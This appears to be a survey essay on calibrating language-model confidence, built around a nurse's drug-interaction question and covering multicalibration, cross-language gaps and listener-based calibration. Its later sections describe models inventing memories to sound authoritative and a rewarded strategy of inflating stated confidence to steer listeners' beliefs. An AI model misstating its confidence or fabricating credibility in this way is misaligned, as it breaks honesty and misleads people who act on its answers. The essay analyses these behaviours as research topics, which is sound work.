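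With a margin of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability that their guesses were correct was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The models marketed for reasoning were much better calibrated than the chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150, and their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48. Their guesses were only slightly more accurate, at 54.2% compared with 52.8%, so the difference was almost entirely in how well they judged their chances of being correct.

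Michael and colleagues caution that the life tables may have been in the models' training data and that the task may not be representative of others. The task also avoids the hardest part of the nurse's problem, which is choosing a reference class. The question specifies the class, such as US men who have reached 80, and the table covers exactly that class. If the question added that the man smokes, the table's figure would no longer be right. The nurse's question names two drugs, and no table determines which class of drug pairs to count.

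### Questions chosen because models get them wrong

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a well-known test of 2,500 academic questions with short, checkable answers. Its makers designed it to be extremely difficult for AI models, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Scale AI publishes a leaderboard for the exam that ranks models by accuracy, and it also uses their stated confidence to calculate a calibration error.

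Choosing questions by how models do on them can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 800 right. If a test-maker keeps only the 200 it got wrong, the model's accuracy on the test is 0% and its confidence is still 80%. Other models that learned from similar text will share many of its mistakes, so they will look overconfident too. A large calibration error on such a test may reflect poor self-knowledge or just the way the questions were chosen.

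The error can also shrink without any gain in self-knowledge. The best score on *Humanity's Last Exam* was 8.3% at its launch and 48.4% in February 2026. A model that always stated 80% confidence would have been overconfident by 72 points with the first score and 32 with the second.

Hard tests are still useful because they show whether an assistant ever lowers its stated confidence. An assistant that states 90% confidence on a question that experts find difficult has missed a sign of difficulty it could have noticed.

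### When the answer key is wrong or the question is unclear

Every calibration figure is calculated as if the answer key were correct. In his audit of the 41 questions about financial documents, Sánchez found two whose answer keys didn't match the source documents. On a test like that, a model that answered everything correctly with 99% confidence would get credit for 39 of 41 answers, or 95%, and would seem slightly overconfident. Such errors matter little for a model that is right half the time, but for one that is nearly always right, their effect can be larger than the miscalibration the test is meant to find.

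Unclear questions cause a different problem. "What is the usual dose?" may have several good answers, depending on the patient. An assistant could know all of them and still be only 50% sure of matching the one in the answer key. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that standard calibration measures treat this uncertainty the same way as a lack of knowledge, although the two call for different responses. More information about the drug would help an assistant that lacks knowledge. If the question is unclear, the assistant should ask which patient the nurse means. She can't tell from "50% sure" alone which problem the assistant has. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also note that researchers haven't settled what counts as correct in a long, open-ended reply, or even which statement the confidence is about.

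### Questions that nobody can grade yet

Some questions have no answer key. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least even odds of settling by a proof or a counterexample. The model gave a probability of success for each on August 12, 2026, and then worked on them until September 1. Nobody knew which conjectures were true, but the researchers could check whether the model had settled them by having its proofs formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step.

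The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved 9 of the 87 problems in the main analysis, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70.

The model chose the problems itself, but that doesn't excuse the result, because a forecaster that is calibrated at every level remains calibrated on the questions to which it gave 50% or more. Selecting questions by the model's forecasts doesn't bias a test of calibration, though selecting them by its mistakes would. However, the forecasts the model would have given less promising problems remain untested.

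Khaitan and colleagues had to judge which problems to count, and they excluded 13. Eight had been solved before the forecasts, two of them by the model while it was preparing the list. Three had no clear true-or-false form. In the other two, the model correctly answered the question as written, but only because the wording left out a condition that the original mathematicians had intended. Counting all 100 problems would have given 13 successes and a Brier score of 0.346, so the exclusions hardly mattered here. They could have changed the verdict if the error had been smaller.

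This experiment tested forecasts of success, which anyone can check once the attempt is over. If the model had instead said it was 80% sure that a conjecture was true, the researchers could have checked its calibration only on conjectures that someone had since settled. Those are probably the easier ones, so even a perfect record on them would be weak evidence about the rest. Similarly, a hospital can check the assistant's answers only about drug pairs that someone has already studied, and the nurse has the least need to ask about those.

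## Calibration to questions like the one the user asked

A model can be calibrated on a large test and still be overconfident on the questions that one person asks. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four pairs of questions and answers, each with 80% confidence. The answers' true chances of being right are 60%, 70%, 90% and 100%. These average 80%, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated if all four pairs come up equally often. But if the 60% and 70% pairs are about countries and the other two are about politics, a user who asks only about countries gets right answers 65% of the time, 15 points below the stated confidence, while one who asks only about politics gets them 95% of the time, 15 points above it.

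### Calibration within each group

Manggala and colleagues propose a stricter standard. Let β be a rule that assigns every pair of a question q and an answer a to one of a fixed number of groups. A model is QA-calibrated if, for every confidence level p and every group s,

P(the answer is right, given that the confidence is p and β(q, a) = s) = p.

If β puts everything in one group, this is ordinary calibration. If β groups by subject, the assistant must be right on 80% of the drug interaction questions it answers with 80% confidence, however well it does on other subjects.

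Their method for achieving this doesn't need anyone to name the groups:

1. A small language model turns each question and its answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. An algorithm splits the pairs in two according to one of these numbers, splits each part again according to another, and continues until it has a set of compact groups.
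3. Within each group, the method sorts answers that someone has already marked into bins by stated confidence.
4. For a new answer, it finds the group and bin, and replaces the stated confidence with the share of right answers there.

If the assistant tells the nurse it is 80% sure, but similar answers given with about that confidence were right 65% of the time, the screen would show 65%. A variant that usually worked better first uses a regression to estimate how confidence relates to accuracy in each group, pulling the estimates for small groups towards the overall pattern.

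Manggala and colleagues tested this on small Mistral and Gemma models. On MMLU, with confidence stated as a number, the average calibration error within groups was:

| | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| Best correction that ignores groups | 0.258 | 0.228 |
| Regression and binning by group | 0.149 | 0.151 |

Part of this gain is built in, because the test uses the same groups that the method corrects. A more independent check measures how often answers above a given confidence are right. Averaged over all cut-offs, their accuracy rose from 0.255 to 0.306 for Mistral and from 0.258 to 0.300 for Gemma, increases not much larger than the margin of error. When Mistral expressed its confidence in words, this measure did not improve.

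### Groups that overlap

The rule β puts each question in exactly one group, but the nurse's question may be about both a blood thinner and a child. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied it to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). They argue that ordinary calibration is too weak for systems that people use for very different tasks, because it lets overconfidence on some questions cancel out underconfidence on others.

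Overlapping groups are harder to correct, because fixing one can upset another. The standard algorithm fixes one violation at a time. At each step it looks at every group and confidence level and finds the one with the largest value of

(share of all answers affected) × (accuracy − confidence)².

It then sets the confidence of those answers to their accuracy. This lowers the Brier score by exactly the value above. The score can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

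Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers, all with 80% confidence, and 800 are right. The hospital's list contains three groups: all answers, answers about blood thinners and answers about children. The true accuracies are:

- 70% for 300 answers about blood thinners in adults;
- 50% for 100 answers about blood thinners in children;
- 80% for 200 other answers about children;
- 95% for the remaining 400.

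The algorithm makes six corrections:

| Group and confidence level | Answers changed | New confidence | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners, at 80% | 400 | 65% | 0.00900 |
| All answers, at 80% | 600 | 90% | 0.00600 |
| Children, at 65% | 100 | 50% | 0.00225 |
| Children, at 90% | 200 | 80% | 0.00200 |
| All answers, at 90% | 400 | 95% | 0.00100 |
| All answers, at 65% | 300 | 70% | 0.00075 |

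Lowering the stated confidence for questions about blood thinners revealed that the answers still at 80% were right 90% of the time, so their figure was too low. In the end, the stated confidence is correct for every kind of question, including those about blood thinners in children, a combination that wasn't on the list. (With other numbers, opposite errors within a group could have cancelled out and gone unnoticed.) The Brier score falls from 0.160 to 0.139, and the confidence now helps show which answers to check.

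### Results with language models

Detommaso and colleagues grouped questions by clustering their embeddings and by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it needed at least high-school knowledge. They tested four open models on six sets of questions. On MMLU, the average Brier score was 0.305 before correction and 0.228 after an ordinary correction that ignored groups. The basic algorithm for correcting by group scored 0.252, worse than the ordinary correction, because it often estimated a group's accuracy from very few answers. Their improved version reached 0.225. It corrects all the answers above or below a confidence level together, and stops when its corrections no longer help on held-out answers.

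Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary recalibration. When Detommaso and colleagues measured calibration within 16 MMLU subjects, the improved algorithm beat ordinary recalibration in all of them, but usually only slightly. Confidence remained badly calibrated in some subjects. In religion, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy was still 0.064, which corresponds to a gap of about 25 percentage points.

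Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, got larger gains by also grouping answers according to how the model had reasoned. They first calibrated confidence scores for Qwen3-8B's answers within topics. Among its answers about computer security with scores of 70% to 80%, the average score (76%) nearly matched the accuracy (75%). But accuracy was only 50% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 91% when it had not. Fewer than a hundred answers fell in this range, so the 50% and 91% figures are rough.

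To form such groups, Fedorova and colleagues had a language model answer questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or took back an earlier claim. The resulting Brier scores on new questions were:

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary recalibration) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
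| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

On three of the four sets, how the model reasoned was more informative than the question's topic. Correcting for reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics, although the algorithm had no information about the topics. The reasoning only needs to have features that correlate with errors; it doesn't have to be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. These results come from one small model, and the method requires access to the reasoning.

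### Who chooses the groups

A hospital could group questions by subject, language, the user's expertise or what the user has disclosed. It could also group them by how serious an error would be, though that depends on what the listener does with the answer. Fedorova and colleagues separate groups that matter in themselves, such as medical questions, from groups that matter only because they reveal errors. They prove that adding a group can lower the Brier score only if it reveals something the existing groups miss. Data can show whether a group does this, but not which groups of people or questions deserve a reliable figure.

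An algorithm can do the entire search for calibration errors. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* describes one that learns to place questions with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the difference between outcome and confidence across neighbouring questions. A penalty keeps it from isolating single questions, where that difference is mostly luck. In a test on artificial data with an overconfident cluster, an underconfident one and a calibrated one, the algorithm's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors, even though the data looked almost perfectly calibrated overall.

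Algorithms left to make the choice favour common errors. Suppose 0.1% of questions concern a deadly interaction, and the assistant's confidence in its answers to them is 50 points too high. Correcting this would lower the Brier score by 0.001 × 0.5² = 0.00025. Correcting a two-point error on all questions would lower it by more, 0.0004. Putting the deadly interaction on the list may not help either. The definition that Detommaso and colleagues use allows the average squared gap in a group to be as large as a tolerance α divided by the group's share of all answers. With α = 0.001, a group that makes up half the answers can be off by about 4 points, but a group that makes up 0.1% can be off by any amount. A hospital that cares about a rare interaction has to collect extra cases of it and test them separately.

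The software must also identify which groups a question belongs to. If the nurse doesn't mention that she works in intensive care, the software can't use the figure for intensive care. But letting her pick the group would be risky, because she could choose whichever one gave the answer she hoped for. Multicalibration avoids this by giving each answer a single figure that takes all its listed groups into account.

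### Finer groups leave fewer cases

Suppose the hospital has marked 20,000 answers, spread evenly over ten confidence levels, 20 subjects, five languages and four levels of expertise. For an accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.16/n) with n answers:

| Answers counted together | Number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Same confidence | 2,000 | 0.9 points |
| Same confidence and subject | 100 | 4 points |
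| Same confidence, subject and language | 20 | 9 points |
| Same confidence, subject, language and expertise | 5 | 18 points |

The finest group is the most similar to the nurse's question, but an accuracy figure based on five answers is almost useless. Even for a group with 20 answers, the accuracy over all 2,000 is a better estimate than the group's own figure if the group's true accuracy is within about 9 points of the overall accuracy.

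A compromise is to average the two, which is the idea behind the regression that Manggala and colleagues use. In a simplified version, if groups' true accuracies typically differ from the overall 80% by 10 points, the best weight for a group of 20 answers is

0.10² / (0.10² + 0.09²) = 0.55.

If 13 of the 20 were right, or 65%, the estimate is 0.55 × 65% + 0.45 × 80%, or about 72%.

Letting the groups overlap also puts more answers in each one. Crossing the subjects, languages and levels of expertise gives 400 groups with 50 answers each. Grouping the answers separately by subject, by language and by level of expertise gives 29 groups, and even a single subject has 1,000 answers, or 100 at each confidence level. With these groups, the hospital can check calibration on questions in Polish and on questions about children, but not on questions in Polish about children.

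Guaranteeing a maximum error requires far more data than keeping the typical error that small. Manggala and colleagues derive a bound that holds for every bin at once, whatever the distribution of the data. To keep the error within 10 points, they recommend about 300 answers per bin for a dataset of 1,000 and about 500 for a dataset of 20,000. At 500 per bin, the hospital's 20,000 answers would fill 40 bins, enough for only four groups with ten confidence levels each.

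### Differences between languages

Good evidence shows that confidence is less reliable in some languages than in others. Terranova and colleagues found English better calibrated than German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, but its advantage over French was not statistically significant. Calibration still differed between languages after they accounted for accuracy. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of the answers it worded with strong certainty in English, compared with 18% in Mandarin.

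Post-training may contribute to miscalibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on examples in widely used languages could also make them considerably more confident in languages with little training text, where their accuracy improved little or not at all.

Differences in accuracy make it hard to compare confidence across languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* tested seven open models on the same exam questions in English and 16 African languages. Token confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The gap nearly vanished when the study matched accuracy by keeping only the hardest English questions. It mostly remained when the study compared questions of equal difficulty in English, but the models were still less accurate on those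 questions in the African languages. The models' confidence may be a weaker signal in these languages, or the questions may just be harder for the models there.

A nurse who asks in Swahili gets less useful confidence, and recalibration only partly helps. Fitting a separate correction for each language cut the ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. The study also measured how many questions a model could answer if it passed the ones it was least sure of to a person to keep its error rate as low as in English. The models could answer only 7.6% of the questions, and recalibration did not raise this share because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. If the models had given the same answers but ranked every correct one above every wrong one, the share would have been 51%.

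A shared cut-off can also accept a smaller share of answers in some languages than in others, even when few of the accepted answers are wrong. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested models that handle a request automatically if their confidence reaches 0.9 and otherwise pass it on. gpt-6-luna handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Across three models and 50 languages, requests that a model got right in both English and another language were 9 to 12 percentage points more likely to be handled automatically in English. In a further test, the cut-off needed to keep errors within 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94, depending on the language. None of these studies compares dialects of the same language.

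### Differences between people

*Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tests whether a patient's identity affects models' confidence. The researchers added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both to 2,364 medical exam questions. The addition was not meant to affect the diagnosis. Nine models answered each version, and the researchers estimated confidence from how much ten sampled answers agreed.

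When the sentence said the patient was homosexual, the Brier score of Llama 3.1 70B rose by 29% from a base of 0.08. It rose by 14% when the sentence said heterosexual, so about half the effect came from adding any such sentence. For GPT-5.1, the most accurate model, the score rose by 6% with "homosexual" and fell by 2% with "heterosexual". These figures don't measure calibration alone, because a Brier score also rises when a model is right less often. The results for GPT-4.1-mini are clearer evidence of miscalibration, since its accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points with "homosexual" while its average confidence fell by only 0.1. In one open-ended case, GPT-5.1 switched from the correct cause of a patient's kidney failure to one linked to HIV, which nothing in the question supported, and its confidence stayed high.

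Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) varied the person asking in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by putting a short biography of the user before each question. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions with no biography.

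Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence. But if an assistant stated the same confidence to everyone, its calibration would differ between users by as much as its accuracy does. The models they tested are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the biographies were caricatures, which may exaggerate the effect. Still, the result complicates using what people disclose to choose a group. If the nurse mentions that English is her second language, the hospital can look up the assistant's record for such users, but the remark may also change the answer she gets.

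### Groups revealed by disagreement

Two models could match the record in every group on the hospital's list, however long the list is, and still give different predictions for many individual cases. Roth and Tolbert argue that these differences are useful because they point to a group in which at least one of the models is wrong.

Suppose two tools estimate the probability that a pair of drugs doesn't interact. For the same 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, tool A gives 90% and tool B gives 60%. At least one tool must be off by 15 points or more, whatever the true share is. A hospital looks up the 1,000 pairs and finds that 70% don't interact, so A was 20 points too high and B was 10 points too low. Setting both to 70% for these pairs lowers A's Brier score by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004 and B's by 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001.

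The general argument works the same way. Say the models differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of cases:

1. Divide those cases into the ones where A's estimate is higher and the ones where B's is. One of these sets contains at least a share ε/2 of all cases.
2. In that set, the models' average estimates differ by more than ε, so at least one model is off by more than ε/2.
3. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by at least (ε/2) × (ε/2)² = ε³/8.

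Because Brier scores can't fall below zero, the models can be corrected only a limited number of times. When the corrections end, the two models agree to within ε on all but a share ε of cases, and neither has become less accurate. For ε = 0.05 and initial Brier scores of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert estimate that this takes about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 cases with known outcomes, ignoring constant factors. The number of cases doesn't depend on how much information the models use about each one.

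This partly answers the question of who chooses the groups, because the models' predictions define each new group and nobody has to think of it in advance. A hospital with two tools that often disagree can collect outcomes for the cases where they disagree and use them to improve at least one of the tools, instead of picking one arbitrarily.

However, agreement doesn't show that both models are right. Two assistants that learned from the same text to treat nosebleeds by tilting the head back would both give that wrong advice, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the mistake. The procedure also needs known outcomes for cases like the ones the models will face.

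### One user with one question

After Roth and Tolbert's procedure, two models can still disagree by any amount on up to 5% of cases, and the nurse's question may be one of them. If she asks about an unusual combination of drugs, her question may be more likely than most to be among those cases.

Alfred's case shows that figures for several groups can together reveal whether one person paid, even when no single group's figures do. In the version that Roth and Tolbert discuss, 10 of the 1,000 people at the rodeo paid, including nine of the ten boy scouts and two of the three Canadians. Nine and two make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. Alfred is the only person who is both, so he paid.

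That result depends on these particular numbers. If 20 people had paid and the other figures were the same, a model could give Alfred any probability from 0 to 1 and still match the average in all three groups, by adjusting its figures for the other scouts and Canadians.

The nurse is usually in this second situation. Suppose her patient takes three drugs and has failing kidneys, and the assistant gives its answer with 72% confidence. The hospital may have good evidence that such figures are right on average for questions about blood thinners, from intensive care, or in her language. Within each of those groups, the assistant could still be much less reliable for patients with this combination of drugs and failing kidneys, if it is reliable enough for others to balance the average. The hospital could find out only by collecting enough similar cases, but the nurse needs to decide tonight.

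## Calibration to what the listener believes and does

The nurse will decide tonight based on what she believes after reading the reply, and her confidence may not match the confidence the assistant stated. Suppose the assistant writes three fluent paragraphs on how the liver breaks down the two drugs and adds that they "probably" don't interact. If she comes away 95% sure and such answers are right 80% of the time, the reply has misled her, even if the assistant meant 80% by "probably". The last candidate standard therefore applies to listeners' beliefs instead of the assistant's statements. Of the claims that listeners come to believe with confidence p, a share p should be right.

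### What people take from an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how far listeners' beliefs are from this standard. They showed 301 people a model's answers with explanations, but not the model's token confidence, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Some participants saw the models' default explanations. The others saw versions of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure".

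| | Model's token confidence | People, default explanation | People, wording matched to token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' token probabilities contained much of that information. On the exam questions, people mostly erred by trusting the models too much. The choice of questions probably exaggerates this, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. As a result, GPT-4o was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment, compared with 85% of the full set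 of 5,000. People who expected it to be right as often as usual would have appeared to trust it too much.

Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The three paragraphs on the liver could therefore reassure the nurse whether or not the answer is right.

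The last column of the table comes from a rule: say "not sure" when token confidence is below one cut-off, "sure" when it is above another, and "somewhat sure" in between. Steyvers and colleagues tested the rule without a new experiment, by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to follow it. They chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. But for GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the default explanations, with an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649.

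In the exam experiments, matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge when to doubt the model, but it didn't make the answers they chose more accurate, because they had no better answer of their own. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The same doubt is more useful to someone who can check the answer, such as a nurse who can phone a pharmacist.

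### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, turned the listener's belief into a definition. A long text makes many claims and has no single confidence to check, so they check what a reader can predict from it. A doctor reads a model's note on a patient, for example, and later has to say which condition the patient has. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if, for every probability p,

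P(the reader's preferred answer is right, given that the reader gives it probability p) = p,

where the probability is over questions, their answers and the texts the model writes. (Stricter versions cover every answer the reader considers.) The reference class now includes a reader as well as a set of questions, and the same text can be calibrated for one reader and not for another.

They trained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, to meet this definition:

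1. Turn a trivia question into a request for a paragraph, such as one about the band that sang "No Distance Left to Run".
2. Sample many paragraphs from the model, and have a second model merge them into one that states each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the merged paragraph gives those figures. Fine-tune the model on the merged paragraphs.
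3. Build a simulated reader from two more models. One extracts the possible answers from a paragraph, and the other gives each a probability.
4. Let the model write new paragraphs, and reward it with the logarithm of the probability that the simulated reader gives to the correct answer.

The second step teaches the model to report its answer agreement, and the fourth scores it against the correct answer. The song is by Blur, so a paragraph that leaves the reader with 5% on Blur scores ln 0.05, or −3.0, while one that leaves the reader with 30% scores −1.2. Because the simulated reader judges each answer separately, its probabilities could add up to more than 1, and the model could then raise its score by making every answer sound certain. A penalty on totals other than 1 removes that incentive.

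The researchers told human readers to ignore anything they already knew. These readers had an ECE of 0.163 with the fine-tuned model and 0.116 after the reinforcement learning. Models trained only to be right gave readers significantly worse calibration and no better accuracy. When the trained model wrote biographies, a task it had not been trained on, the ECE over individual claims was still 0.266. Band and colleagues also note that many of the model's confidence statements were fairly unambiguous, such as percentages, so the good results with human readers are little evidence of how well words like "probably" work.

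Listeners also respond to signals that don't mention confidence. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) found models adding authority to their answers with invented memories, such as having seen a film "on the big screen". In the paper's training method, a simulated listener accepts or rejects each reply with the answer blanked out, so it has to judge by the phrasing. Training favours replies that lead the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and treats accepting a wrong answer as the worst outcome. In a small test with five people and just under 80 answers from each model, the number of wrong answers people accepted fell from 32 to 17 after training, while the number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30.

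*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that edits a model's replies without changing the model. The method first estimates a confidence for the reply, for instance from the agreement among 20 samples, and corrects that estimate using questions with known answers. It then looks up the five hedges whose perceived strength is closest to the corrected figure, and a language model uses them to rewrite the reply. When the initial estimate came from answer agreement, the method reduced the calibration error of the wording by an average of 30% to 62% in nine tests, six of which used a correction fitted on a different set of questions. Three small language models served as the readers in these tests. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ones, but the method still needs a trial in which people read the rewritten replies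 and make forecasts.

### Why "probably" means different numbers to different people

When an assistant says "probably" instead of giving a percentage, readers have to estimate the probability themselves. They base the estimate on the rest of the sentence, which may contain a second hedge, and on the reply's subject, length and tone. They also differ in how they read the word itself. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants agreed only moderately about which of the nine styles of explanation deserved more confidence. The correlation between two participants' average ratings of the styles was about 0.55 on the exam questions and 0.34 on the trivia questions.

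Yeh and colleagues therefore represent a hedged statement by a spread of perceived probabilities, using a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It has a mean m and a concentration k that measures how much readers agree, and its standard deviation is

√(m(1 − m)/(k + 1)).

If readers take a hedge to mean 70% on average, the standard deviation of their interpretations is about 14 percentage points when k is 10 and 5 when k is 100. So two hedges with the same average interpretation can differ greatly in how reliably they communicate that probability.

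Readers' average belief can be accurate even when individual readers are miscalibrated. Suppose answers marked "probably" are right 70% of the time, and one nurse takes the word to mean 55% while another takes it to mean 85%. Their average belief is exactly right, but if both want to be at least 75% sure before giving two drugs together, the first will refuse every time and the second will go ahead every time. An assistant could prevent much of this misreading by writing "probably (about 70%)".

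### Equal stakes as the reference class

Beliefs matter to the nurse because of what she does with them, and what she does has costs. Höltgen proves a result that connects the two. Let pᵢ be the probability someone gives to event i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Let uᵢ(1) and uᵢ(0) be the utilities of the two outcomes, meaning numbers for how good each would be. Then

sum of [yᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ)uᵢ(0)] = sum of [pᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ)uᵢ(0)],

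provided the probabilities are calibrated on each set of events with the same uᵢ(1) and on each set with the same uᵢ(0). The left side is the total the person actually gets, and the right side is the total they would predict by adding up expected utilities. The proof sorts the events by utility. Within each set, the total depends only on how many of the events occur, and calibration means that the probabilities add up to that number.

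For example, say the assistant tells the nurse that two drugs don't interact in 100 cases, each with 90% confidence, and she believes the figure and gives both drugs. In 80 cases an interaction would be mild, with a loss of 1, and in 20 it would be deadly, which for the sake of the example counts as a loss of 100. The assistant is wrong ten times in all, so it is perfectly calibrated over the 100 cases:

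| | Cases | Wrong answers predicted | Wrong answers | Loss predicted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Deadly | 20 | 2 | 4 | 200 | 400 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 10 | 208 | 406 |

The actual loss of 406 is almost twice the predicted loss, because too many of the errors occur in the deadly cases. If confidence had been 92.5% in the mild cases and 80% in the deadly ones, the predicted loss would have matched the actual loss.

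The error can also lead her to make the wrong choice. Suppose she could ask for a safe but less effective substitute, at a loss of 15. If she relies on the 90% figure, she calculates an expected loss of 10 from giving both drugs in a potentially deadly case, so she declines the substitute. The true expected loss is 20, so over the 20 potentially deadly cases she loses 400 instead of the 300 she would have lost with substitutes.

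The right reference class therefore depends on what is at stake. A pharmacology student who loses one mark for any wrong answer could predict the score exactly from the confidence stated in the same 100 answers, because all the cases have equal stakes. The hospital needs calibration among the deadly cases separately, which multicalibration could provide if someone listed them as a group. In one respect this requirement is weaker than the usual one, because only the average confidence across the deadly cases has to match the accuracy. If the assistant stated 70% in ten of the deadly cases and 90% in the other ten, and was right in eight of each, both figures would be wrong, but the hospital could still use them to predict the four errors and the loss of 400.

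They might not lead to good choices, however. If the nurse uses a substitute whenever confidence is below 85%, she will use it in the first ten cases and not in the second, so she needs the figures to be right within each ten. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) uses a requirement of this kind, calibration over the cases in which a forecast leads to a given action. It also shows that small differences in belief can matter a great deal near a cut-off. The nurse would use the substitute at 84% but not at 86%. Resolving disagreements between two models, as Roth and Tolbert recommend, can even improve both models' Brier scores while moving patients to the wrong side of a cut-off.

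Calibration by stakes can only support a choice between a few sensible policies. A person who makes d yes-or-no decisions could make them in 2ᵈ combinations, and Höltgen points out that comparing all of these by expected utility would require perfect predictions.

### When the helpful figure is not the honest one

If the goal is for the listener to end up with an accurate belief, a false statement may sometimes serve it better than a true one. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. People judged which period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed, whether a comment was sarcastic or how much someone earned. They then saw the average answer of earlier participants, presented as an AI's advice with a confidence level, and could revise their own answer. The advice was roughly calibrated and more accurate than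 most people, but participants changed their answers only about half the time.

The researchers trained a small neural network to predict how people would react to advice, and used it to find how to change the stated confidence so that people's final answers improved most. The resulting rule overstated confidence. New participants who saw the inflated figures did better on nearly all the tasks. In a British follow-up using two of the tasks, their final answers were 5.2 percentage points more accurate than those of people who saw the original figures. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the AI can mislead users this way, and they don't recommend the method for practical use. Exaggeration helped here because the advice was usually better than the judgment it replaced, so it could make an expert who knows more than the assistant less accurate.

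Training on readers' forecasts would teach a model the same trick. Suppose a nurse discounts every figure, moving only three-quarters of the way from 50% to the number she hears. If the assistant honestly says 80%, she believes 72.5%. If it says 90%, she believes 80%, which is correct. Under the logarithmic reward, the honest figure scores an average of −0.515 and the inflated one −0.500. A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for honesty when it scores the stated figure, but here it scores the listener's belief, so the assistant does best by saying whatever produces the right belief.

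One can defend saying 90% as good communication. A speaker who knows that a listener hears "possible" as "unlikely" is right to choose another word. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has, and what a statement conveys depends partly on how people hear it. On that reading, an assistant that says 80% to this nurse conveys too little confidence.

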